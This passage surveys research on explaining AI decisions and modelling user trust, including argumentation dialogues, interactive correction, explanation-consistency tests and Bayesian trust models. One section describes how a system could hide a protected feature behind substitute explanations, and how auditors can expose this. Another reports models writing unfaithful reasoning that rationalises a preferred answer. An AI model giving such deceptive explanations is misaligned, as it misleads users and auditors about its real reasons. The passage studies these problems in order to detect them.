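They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the user's updated model implies the system's decision. The proof relies on a rule that she adds the system's premises to her model and removes whatever conflicts with them. This rule is easier to accept because the model represents what she thinks the system believes. The trainee at the credit union could understand a refusal in this way and still think it wrong.

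*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) allows for a user who only partly believes an argument. The system keeps a probability for each model the user might have. After each of the system's arguments, the user rates her trust in it from 0 to 1, and a formula converts the rating into a probability p that she accepts it. The system then rescales its probabilities so that those of the models that fit the argument add up to p.

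Suppose the system argues that a venue can cater because it has a kitchen and any venue with a kitchen can cater. The user may believe or reject each of "has a kitchen" and "can cater", and the system starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Only the combination in which she believes both fits the whole argument. If she rates her trust at 0.6, p is about 0.62, so the probability of that combination rises from 0.25 to 0.62. If she then says, with 90% certainty, that there is no kitchen, it falls to 0.08. If the two statements had come in the opposite order, it would have ended at 0.62. The rule has a built-in recency effect because the latest statement always gets its full probability.

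In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 143 people discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an AI assistant. They read its arguments, rated their trust in them, and chose one of five replies that the researchers had written. Average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.63 among the 44 people who did two rounds, and from 0.51 to 0.66 among the 99 who did three. Participants chose how many rounds to do, and the experiment had no comparison group. The arguments also varied in strength, so trust may have risen because the later ones were stronger.

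### Exchanging arguments until views agree

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, let the system change its view as well. Each side has a private set of arguments that support or attack a claim or one another, and gives each argument an initial weight between 0 and 1. The sides take turns making a supporting or attacking argument public. The other side must add it to its own set but chooses its weight. The exchange stops when both sides are for the claim, both against it or both neutral, or when neither has anything more to add.

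Their worked example uses letters for the arguments. With their numbers, it could be a disagreement between the trainee and the loan system about an applicant:

| Argument | Role | System's weight | Trainee's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will repay | The claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| He has three other loans | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| His income is high | Supports the claim | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| He took out the loans this year | Supports the point about loans | 0.6 | Not known to her |
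| The loans are small | Attacks the point about loans | Not known to it | 0.6 |
| His job is permanent | Supports the point about income | Not known to it | 0.5 |

Each argument's score starts at its weight, w. If its supporters outscore its attackers by d, the score rises to w + (1 − w)d. If the attackers outscore the supporters by d, it falls to w − wd. For the system, the point about loans scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the claim scores 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336. The trainee's score for the claim is 0.712. A score above 0.5 counts as supporting the claim, so the trainee supports it and the system does not.

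The system mentions the three loans and the trainee mentions the income. Both sides already knew these arguments, so nothing changes. The system then adds that the loans date from this year. If the trainee gives this new argument a weight of 0.2, her score for repayment drops to 0.648 and she still expects the borrower to repay. If she gives it a weight of 1, her score drops to 0.432 and the two sides agree that the borrower will default. Rago and colleagues suggest that this weight could reflect her trust in the system.

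The argument a speaker finds strongest is not always the one most likely to persuade. Suppose she chose 0.2. She can now reply that the loans are small or that the job is permanent, and she finds the point about the loans stronger. If the system gives her arguments the same weights she does, the point about the loans raises its score only to 0.42, while the point about the job raises it to 0.546 and the exchange ends with both agreeing that he will repay.

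Rago and colleagues prove that the same set of public arguments leads to the same final views, regardless of who contributed each argument or in what order. Their model therefore cannot produce an order effect, whereas Tang and colleagues' update rule does.

Tests of the model with simulated users ran 1,000 exchanges on randomly generated arguments for each setting. When the user stayed silent and the system gave up to four direct arguments, 8.6% of exchanges ended in agreement. When the user argued back and the system gave one argument at a time, 18.8% did. Agreement rose to 55.5% when the system also gave full weight to everything the user told it. The system's original view then prevailed in a fifth of the agreements, compared with about four fifths when it gave the user's arguments no weight, so most of the extra agreement came from the system changing its view. The simulation had no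 right or wrong answers, so more agreement does not mean better decisions.

### Correcting the system's reasons

The user has most control in explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed for systems that learn from people while they use them. It extends active learning, in which a system chooses unlabelled cases and asks a person for the right labels. Their algorithm, CAIPI, starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and works as follows:

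1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Choose an unlabelled case that should be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
3. Predict its label and produce a local explanation of the prediction.
4. Show the user the case, the prediction and the explanation, and ask for corrections.
5. Add the corrected case to the labelled ones, along with any new examples that the correction generates, and retrain.
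6. Repeat from step 2 until the allowed number of rounds runs out or the model is good enough.

Teso and Kersting generate the explanation with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs and shows which parts of the input mattered most. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have mattered.

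Suppose the loan system correctly predicts a default, but its explanation highlights the applicant's postcode. The trainee marks the postcode as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the application with different postcodes, labels them all "defaults", and adds them to the training data. Because the label stays the same when the postcode changes, a model that fits these copies is likely to rely less on the postcode.

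Teso and Kersting tested such corrections on 70,000 images of clothing, each with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image as a correction raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%. In another test, two rules fitted all the labels equally well. Corrections steered one type of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type. In both tests, a program supplied the corrections without errors.

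They tested trust with 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a system learn to classify images of nine black or white pixels, and knew that the correct rule was to label an image positive if both top corners were white. All three sessions had five rounds and used the same images and predictions. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations highlighted the two top corners from the fourth round on. In the remaining session, they never settled on the right pixels. The table gives the share of students who answered yes to each question.

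| Question | No explanations | Explanations became right | Explanations stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Wrong explanations more than halved the share of students who thought the system had learned to classify correctly, even though the outputs were identical. This is direct evidence that a series of explanations can change what people believe about a system's competence. But the sample was tiny, and each student saw all three sessions, so one session could have influenced the next. The students could also check every explanation against a rule they already knew, which users of a real system often cannot do.

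None of the participants corrected anything, so the study did not test how making corrections affects trust. Studies by Honeycutt and by Pesenti did ask people to correct explanations. Teso and Kersting themselves note that the loop might lower trust, because a system that picks the cases where its predictions are least certain will show its user an unusually large number of mistakes. A user who judged the system from those cases would underestimate its accuracy.

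### When the search for an explanation runs out of time

The models so far assume that the two sides will find an explanation if they keep going. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, ask when it makes sense to give up. They represent what each side knows as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find one that the user already has and show how the two connect. For example, an engineer could explain a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor by starting from the doctor's experience of seeking second opinions. But the engineer may not think of that before the consultation ends.

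At each step, the explainer tries one concept. If the user shares it, the explanation succeeds and both sides benefit. If not, the step lowers both sides' payoffs, and they decide whether to continue. In the simplest version, every concept in the explainer's network links to every other. If the explainer has N concepts and the user shares K of them, the expected number of steps is N / (K + 1). With 300 concepts, that is 150 steps if they share one concept, 30 if they share nine, and 10 if they share 29.

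Neither side knows how many concepts they share, and each failure suggests that there are fewer than they thought. Suppose they consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt has a one in two chance of success, but after one failure the next has only about a one in three chance. If each attempt takes effort worth 40% of the benefit of success, they should stop after one failure. This holds even if they share half of the concepts, because they can't know that they do. People who are confident from the start that they share a certain amount should persist longer. For the same overlap, an explainer who knows more is less likely to hit on a shared concept early, so greater expertise can make explanation less worthwhile.

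Truong and colleagues conclude that a user who can't get an explanation must either reject the output or accept it on trust. They consider trust a poor substitute for an explanation because she can't adapt or pass on what she doesn't understand. They also warn that fluent but false explanations from a language model could lead her to trust it early and ask for fewer explanations later.

The mathematics shows that giving up can be rational, but it does not include trust as a variable. Whether the user trusts the output after giving up depends on whether she can reject it or check it in some other way, and Truong and colleagues recommend that developers establish reliability through independent checks. The search is also harder than necessary because the user never says what she knows. The doctor could mention second opinions herself, just as the commander's answer about the collapsed path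 made one of the robot's explanations unnecessary.

### What each model assumes about the user

| Model | Main assumptions about the user | What the work described here tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | She accepts every correction and can work out the best plan from what she believes | Judging plans after corrections, which mostly went well, and asking for corrections, which often departed from the theory |
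| Argumentative exchanges | She argues truthfully and combines arguments by a fixed formula, regardless of order | Nothing, as all the users were simulated |
| CAIPI | She knows the right label and which parts of the input should matter | Judging a system from its explanations, but not correcting it |
| The search model | She accepts any chain of links that starts from a concept she knows, however long | Nothing, as the results are mathematical or simulated |

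The assumption that users accept what the system tells them looks doubtful. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study gave the assistant's first arguments an average trust of only about 0.5 out of 1. A user with that level of trust might not adopt a correction to her model of a plan, or might stop following a long chain of reasoning halfway through.

CAIPI needs a user who knows better than the system, and the trainee did not always know better. At query 3 she expected the applicant to repay, while the system correctly predicted a default. If she had been teaching the system, she would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and it would have retrained on her mistake. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections from non-experts, but that requires a way to tell when the user is wrong.

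## Tests of whether a system's explanations agree across queries

A user who doesn't know the right outputs can still check whether a system's explanations agree with one another. Researchers and auditors do the same with many more queries and compare the explanations. Most of their tests don't involve users, so they show what a person might see in a session but not how that person would react.

### Why one explanation cannot expose a misleading explainer

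*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a bouncer who turns a guest away because of her skin colour but tells her it was because of her shoes. She can check only that she is wearing those shoes and that she didn't get in, and the explanation fits both facts.

Suppose a lender's system uses applicants' ages and the lender wants to hide this. For each query, it can do the following:

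1. Compute the real output, using age.
2. Find a substitute classifier that ignores age but gives the same output for this applicant.
3. Return the real output with an explanation of the substitute.

When there are only two possible outputs, every classifier that ignores age can be paired with another that also ignores age and gives the opposite output for every input. Exactly half of these classifiers therefore match the real output for any one applicant and can serve as substitutes, so a single explanation can never show that the system uses age.

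Several queries can reveal that a lender is hiding a feature it uses, because the lender needs a new substitute each time. If two applicants differ only in age and get different outputs, no explanation that leaves out age can account for both. Le Merrer and Trédan call these an incoherent pair, and prove that every classifier that uses a hidden feature has at least one. Even an explainer that draws on the history of queries cannot account for such a pair without the hidden feature.

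Inconsistencies can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 bank customers and chose four features to hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced customers' values for these features with those of other customers. Replacing all four changed the output 4.25% of the time, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time.

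From these rates, they calculate that an auditor who wants 99% confidence that a system has no incoherent pairs must test 160 pairs for all four features together, or 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. Treating each pair as an independent trial lowers these numbers to 107 and about 1,700, still far more than anyone would try in an ordinary session. An operator can also block accounts that submit too many queries. An auditor who finds one incoherent pair has proof that the system uses a hidden feature, but can't rule that out by failing to find one.

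### A score for consistency

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure agreement with a consistency score, which is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same output. This score differs from logical consistency.

To estimate the score from a sample, one compares each case with the others that received the same explanation, then averages the results. Here are ten invented loan applications:

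| Explanation | Outputs | Score for each case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above £25,000 | 4 repay, 1 defaults | 3/4 for each "repays", 0 for the "defaults" | 3 |
| More than two other loans | 4 default | 1 | 4 |
| Income of £25,000 or less | 1 defaults | 0, as there is no other case to compare | 0 |

The total is 7 out of 10, so the estimated score is 0.7.

This score would miss the conflict that the trainee noticed at query 3, because the broad rule and the narrow rule are different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues define a companion measure, sufficiency, that covers every input an explanation applies to, including inputs that received a different explanation. The rule from query 1 also applies to queries 3, 4 and 5, two of which had the output "repays". Query 1 therefore scores 1 for consistency but 2/3 for sufficiency. A user who read the narrow rule as an exception to the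 broad one would see no conflict.

Neither measure works when every explanation is unique. In a test on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues included an explainer that highlighted every word. Its true score was 1, but its estimated score was 0 because no explanation appeared twice. They prove that this problem can't be solved in general, because a perfect explainer and one with a score of 0.5 can give identical explanations on any finite sample.

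A chatbot's free-text explanations are rarely identical, so an auditor has to group similar ones before measuring consistency, and how they are grouped can determine the result. Dasgupta and colleagues grouped explanations from SHAP, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. On one income dataset, grouping raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to between 0.11 and 0.95, depending on the grouping method.

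### Different explanations for the same input

Explanations can disagree in three ways, and each fault has its own test. An explainer may explain the same input differently on repeated calls, explain nearly identical inputs differently, or give explanations that contradict each other.

The simplest test is to run an explainer several times on the same input and check whether its explanations agree. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) show five explanations of the same input that differ from run to run. Such differences can arise because many rule explainers generate random artificial inputs near the original and fit rules to the model's outputs for them, so each run uses different data.

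Language models' explanations of their own choices also vary when a query is repeated. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a financial advisor for a client and rank the three facts about the client that mattered most. When the models described the facts in their own words, 93% of the ranked positions changed on a repeated query. When they had to name the facts from a fixed list, 24% changed, so much of the variation was in the wording.

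The output may change between runs too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, notes that this complicates tests of whether they are faithful. An auditor should compare the outputs first, because if they differ, the user may need a new explanation.

### Different explanations for nearly identical inputs

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on classifying texts such as news items and film reviews. To explain an output, they removed each word in turn and picked the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Then they altered the text slightly, for example with typos, missing words or a paraphrase, and checked whether the top word stayed the same.

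The top word changed in 8.3% of comparisons for Llama 70B and in 47.5% for BERT, an older and much smaller model. The figures were similar (7.5% and 47.1%) when Zhang and colleagues counted only the comparisons in which the output stayed the same. A user who corrected a typo could therefore get the same output for an apparently different reason.

Some of these changes are unavoidable because deleting words can remove the top word itself. Synonyms and paraphrases, which preserve the meaning, changed the top word only 2 to 3% of the time in both older and newer models.

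### Explanations that contradict each other

*Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test for contradictions between free-text explanations. The model tested predicted whether one sentence follows from another and explained its answer. Given that a man was snowboarding in midair, it accepted the statement that he was outside in the snow, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It then rejected the statement that he was outside, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

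They found such pairs with an automatic search:

1. Take an explanation and write statements that contradict it, for example by removing "not".
2. Use a second model, which works backwards from explanations to inputs, to propose an input that might produce one of those statements.
3. Submit that input to the original model and check whether its explanation matches the statement word for word.

Starting from 9,824 inputs, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the proposed inputs realistic, which implies about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the starting inputs. Users would not meet contradictions at this rate, because the search was designed to provoke them. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed. However, the search missed every contradiction that wasn't a word-for-word match.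 *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) describes a faster and more general version of the search.

More recent language models contradict themselves on simple questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write out before answering in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the two hemispheres and answered no. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument looks plausible to someone who sees only that one.

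Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other and the difference fitted a general lean towards yes or no. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, 0.04% (two pairs), when it could reason at length before answering. Without that extra reasoning, its rate was 1.84%, higher than the 0.45% for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

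The cause is uncertain. Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model leans towards an answer and then builds an argument for it, partly because they could detect some of the lean in its internal activity before it began reasoning.

A model can also fail to recognise its own examples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by having models produce an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judge in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. Their incoherence scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, where lower is better.

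Reversed questions work only for comparisons. For other topics, *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns an explanation into yes-or-no follow-up questions and the answers consistent with it. In the best version, reviewers judged 45% of the questions fully suitable, and 30% of attempts produced no usable question or expected answer. An automatic count of contradictions would therefore include some of the program's own mistakes.

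### Whether an explanation predicts the next answer

Explanations can agree with one another and all be false. A stricter test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Hong and Roth asked their participants to make such predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, with five other language models as the predictors. The questions came from seven datasets and included, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The related question differed from the original in at most two details, and each predictor made its prediction both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

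(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation removes a fifth of the errors. Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. A model's own explanations also helped predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who relied on the first explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

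The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but reported much room for improvement with medical suggestions. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since the language models that Hong and Roth used as judges gained no more from step-by-step reasoning than from an explanation written after the answer.

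Behaviour in real conversations may be harder to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected responses, mostly to prompts from real users, and measured how edits to the prompts changed them. They gave a predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions. This is a reason not to assume that success with short patient descriptions carries over to open conversation, though it does not contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested models' own explanations.

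Pawar and colleagues tested a model's explanations for its choice of advisor by changing facts about the client one at a time. In 57.6% of recommendations, a fact the model hadn't named affected the choice more than the weakest of the three it had named. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the figure was 25.8%, partly because each prompt had at most four risky features to choose from.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model by rewarding it when its explanations and behaviour match. After this training, the rules that models gave for refusing requests better predicted what they refused.

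### When disagreement is a fault

If a model always processes the same input in the same way, any difference between its explanations on repeated calls must come from the explainer. Both explanations may still be true. For example, an applicant with a high income and no other loans might satisfy two rules that each guarantee the output "repays". An explainer that picks one of these rules at random can give different explanations on different calls, and each will be correct.

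When explanations for nearly identical inputs differ, the model itself may be the cause. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between similar cases, and that faithful explanations must then change too. The trainee's loan system has a threshold at £25,000, so applicants with £24,900 and £25,100 should get different explanations. Making the two explanations look alike would hide how the system works. Users may also think two cases are similar because of features that the model ignores.

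Contradictory explanations always indicate a fault, but the fault may be in the model rather than the explanations. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that looks at a picture of a dog. When asked whether the picture shows an animal, it answers yes because there is a dog, but when asked whether it shows a husky, it answers no because there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog during the first query and missed it during the second, in which case both explanations accurately describe how a faulty model reached its answers.

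One can test whether an explanation is accurate by changing what it cites and checking whether the output changes. Karvonen and colleagues did this when the language model Gemma 3 misread a line of code, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A user could try the same edit during a session, but a single attempt would prove little, because four of the 30 original responses did not contain the error either.

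## Mathematical models of how trust changes with experience

A contradiction between two explanations affects trust only if the user notices it and thinks less of the system as a result. Predicting that reaction requires a model of the user. Psychologists and engineers have proposed several such models, but nearly all take as input whether each output was right or wrong, which is simpler than an explanation.

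### The Bayesian benchmark

A user starts with some idea of how accurate a system is, and each output gives her a reason to revise it. Bayes' rule determines how far she should go. Suppose the system's accuracy is constant, its errors are independent of one another, and her initial belief has a convenient mathematical form called a beta distribution. Her estimate should then be:

expected accuracy = (S × prior mean + successes) ÷ (S + all trials)

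The prior mean is her initial estimate, and S is the number of trials she counts it as. With S = 10 and a prior mean of 0.70, she reasons as if she had already seen seven right outputs and three wrong ones. One failure lowers her estimate to 7/11, or 0.636, whereas one success would have raised it to 8/11, or 0.727.

The same failure would lower the estimate to 0.47 if S were 2, but only to 0.69 if S were 100. These differences shrink as evidence accumulates. After 12 correct outputs in 20 trials, the three users would estimate 0.61 (S = 2), 0.63 (S = 10) and 0.68 (S = 100). Researchers can estimate S by recording people's beliefs after every answer.

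The formula counts successes and failures equally, but the failure moved her estimate by 0.064 and the success by only 0.027, because she already expected the system to be right. When a user's current estimate is m, a failure moves it m ÷ (1 − m) times as far as a success does, which is 2.3 times at 0.70 and 4 times at 0.80.

By this benchmark, the trainee's mistake at query 5 was reasonable. Suppose she began with S = 10 and a prior mean of 0.70 for both the system and herself. Over the first four queries, the system was right every time, which raised its estimate to 0.79, and her own first guesses were right three times, which raised hers to 0.71. When they disagreed, she therefore had more reason to trust the system. But the formula treats all applicants alike, so it cannot represent a belief that the system is good with some applicants and poor with others, which is what she needed to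 know.

### Separate weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let successes and failures count for different amounts. Their model describes a person's trust with two numbers, α and β:

mean trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed success weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed failure weight to β. If both weights are 1, the model is the Bayesian benchmark, with S equal to the initial α + β.

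Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call continuity, negativity bias and stabilization:

- **Continuity.** Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust at the moment before.
- **Negativity bias.** A failure usually changes trust more than a success does.
- **Stabilization.** An average person's trust settles down over repeated use of the same system.

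Much of the evidence for the first two comes from a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. The evidence for stabilization comes from a 2017 experiment with simulated drones.

Suppose a user's trust starts at Beta(6, 4), where α = 6 and β = 4, so her mean trust is 0.60. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β. If her first experience is a failure, she moves to Beta(6, 7) and her trust falls from 0.60 to 0.46. If she sees 40 successes first, she reaches Beta(46, 4) and a trust of 0.92. The same failure then moves her to Beta(46, 7), and her trust falls only to 0.87.

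Stabilization is useful if the system's accuracy is constant, as Guo and Yang assume, but it makes the user slow to notice a change. If the system broke down completely after those 40 successes, she would see 14 failures in a row before her trust fell to 0.50.

The unequal weights also have a permanent effect. In the long run, trust in a system with accuracy r settles at:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

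If a user gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, her trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.57, however long she uses it. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.80, which matches the system's accuracy. A user with a fixed negativity bias therefore never becomes calibrated.

### How strong the negativity bias is

Yang and colleagues measured the bias in a memory test with 75 people. Participants studied 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen. An automated aid then recommended one of the two without explanation, and they could change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

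| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures clearly lowered trust more than successes raised it. The drop was 2.6 times the rise when people's own answers were wrong throughout and 3.1 times when they were right throughout. But the Bayesian benchmark produces ratios of that size for anyone who estimates the AI's accuracy at between 0.72 and 0.76, and average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 in the three accuracy groups. Much of the apparent bias could therefore be a normal response to surprising failures.

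The final ratings may reflect a real bias, because all three were 6 to 13 points below the aid's accuracy. But this comparison assumes that people treat a trust scale as a measure of percentage accuracy, which they may not.

The fitted weights in the Beta model are a better test of negativity bias because the model already allows for surprise. Guo and Yang found that failure weights were generally larger than success weights. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people and again found a larger average failure weight, 2.57 against 1.64. However, this difference came from a group of 25 people who trusted the system very little and had an average failure weight of 6.48 and a success weight of 0.43. In the largest group, with 91 people, the success weight was larger, at 2.21 against 1.88. A strong negativity bias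 may be a trait of some users rather than a general rule.

The table above also shows that a wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points when it led the user to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 when the user ignored it. A right recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed the user's answer. A model with one weight for all failures and another for all successes cannot reproduce either difference.

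### Why order does not matter in the Beta model

In the Beta model, a user's final trust depends only on how many successes and failures she has seen. Their order does not matter because the model adds a fixed weight for each one.

Suppose the trainee starts at Beta(6, 4) with the same weights as before, and during her session the system is right four times and then wrong once. Her trust would rise from 0.60 to 0.71 and then fall to 0.59. If the failure came first, her trust would drop to 0.46 and then rise to 0.59. The early failure causes the larger drop because she has little experience to offset it, but the successes that follow also raise her trust more than they would from a higher starting point.

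Her average trust over the five queries would still differ, at 0.66 with the failure last and 0.53 with the failure first. An experiment that averages trust or reliance over a whole session could therefore find a difference between the two orders even if everyone followed this model exactly. Only the final measurement tests whether order has a lasting effect.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn published a model in 1992 in which order does matter. It describes how people revise their belief in any claim, such as "this system is reliable", as evidence arrives. The general form, as *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* states it, is:

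new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether each item counts for or against the claim, the reference point is zero, so supporting evidence has a positive strength and opposing evidence a negative one.

The weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of opposing evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one. In the simplest version of the model, the weight for opposing evidence equals the current belief, and the weight for supporting evidence equals 1 minus the current belief.

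Suppose the user's belief starts at 0.60, and a success has a strength of 0.3 and a failure −0.3:

- **Success, then failure.** The success adds 0.3 × 0.40, which takes her to 0.72. The failure subtracts 0.3 × 0.72, so she ends at 0.50.
- **Failure, then success.** The failure subtracts 0.3 × 0.60, which takes her to 0.42. The success adds 0.3 × 0.58, so she ends at 0.59.

She ends with more trust when the success comes last, which is a recency effect. In this version, the two orders' final trust levels differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, whatever her starting trust. If all the evidence points the same way, order makes no difference.

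The table compares the three models for a user whose trust starts at 0.60. The benchmark has S = 10, and the Beta model has weights of 1 and 3.

| Model | Success, then failure | Failure, then success | Four successes, then a failure | A failure, then four successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Beta model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Belief adjustment | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

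In the belief-adjustment model, trust never stabilizes, because the latest item affects it as much after a hundred trials as after one. After only five queries, the model's predictions for the two orders differ by 0.23. Experiments that change only the order of a system's errors can therefore distinguish this model from the other two.

Support for the recency prediction comes mainly from studies of other kinds of judgement. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students identified aircraft on a simulated naval radar as friendly or hostile. After 50 trials with feedback, they rated an aircraft that was off the commercial air routes but identified itself as a commercial plane. They rated it as friendlier when the identification came last, even though practice had taught them most of the real probabilities. *Order effects in belief updating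 with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also reports a recency effect that persisted after training and was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the model predicts.

Accounting researchers have used the model widely because auditors evaluate evidence piece by piece, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews their studies. An auditor or a radar operator uses each clue to judge one case, whereas a user judges a system by its record over many cases. The user may expect occasional errors and treat the latest one as part of that record.

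The recency prediction also depends on people revising their belief after each item. In many trust experiments, participants rate their trust after every trial, which could encourage them to do this. If so, the ratings might cause some of the measured recency effect, and users who aren't interrupted for ratings might show less of it.

### How well the Beta model predicts individuals

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people, each of whom completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones while an automated detector alerted them to possible threats in the drones' pictures. The detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and gave no explanations. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

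Guo and Yang predicted a person's trust by fitting the model to the other 38 participants, then adjusting it with that person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo, a later model by Xu and Dudek.

These results are good, but they make the model look somewhat better than it is. Guo and Yang removed the inputs about users' behaviour from the rival models so that all three used only the detector's performance. They also did not compare the model with the simplest prediction, that trust has stayed the same since the last rating. That prediction might do well, since continuity and stabilization both imply that trust changes slowly. The test data came from the same 2017 experiment that had suggested stabilization, so they did not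 test that property independently.

The model also needs regular ratings from the person. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Increasing the number of initial ratings from five to 40 reduced the error only a little, from 0.076 to 0.068.

### Types of user

The average error conceals large differences between people. Guo and Yang used a clustering algorithm to group participants by their average trust and by how well the model predicted them. It found three types:

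- **Bayesian decision makers**, whose trust follows the model closely.
- **Oscillators**, whose trust swings widely in ways the model does not predict.
- **Disbelievers**, whose trust is always low.

Chung and Yang found the same three types of participant in a similar task with a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. A red or green bar showed the detector's result, and participants learned after each trial whether it had been correct. Chung and Yang classified 91 participants as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. The model's typical error was about 0.06 for the first two types and 0.24 for the oscillators.

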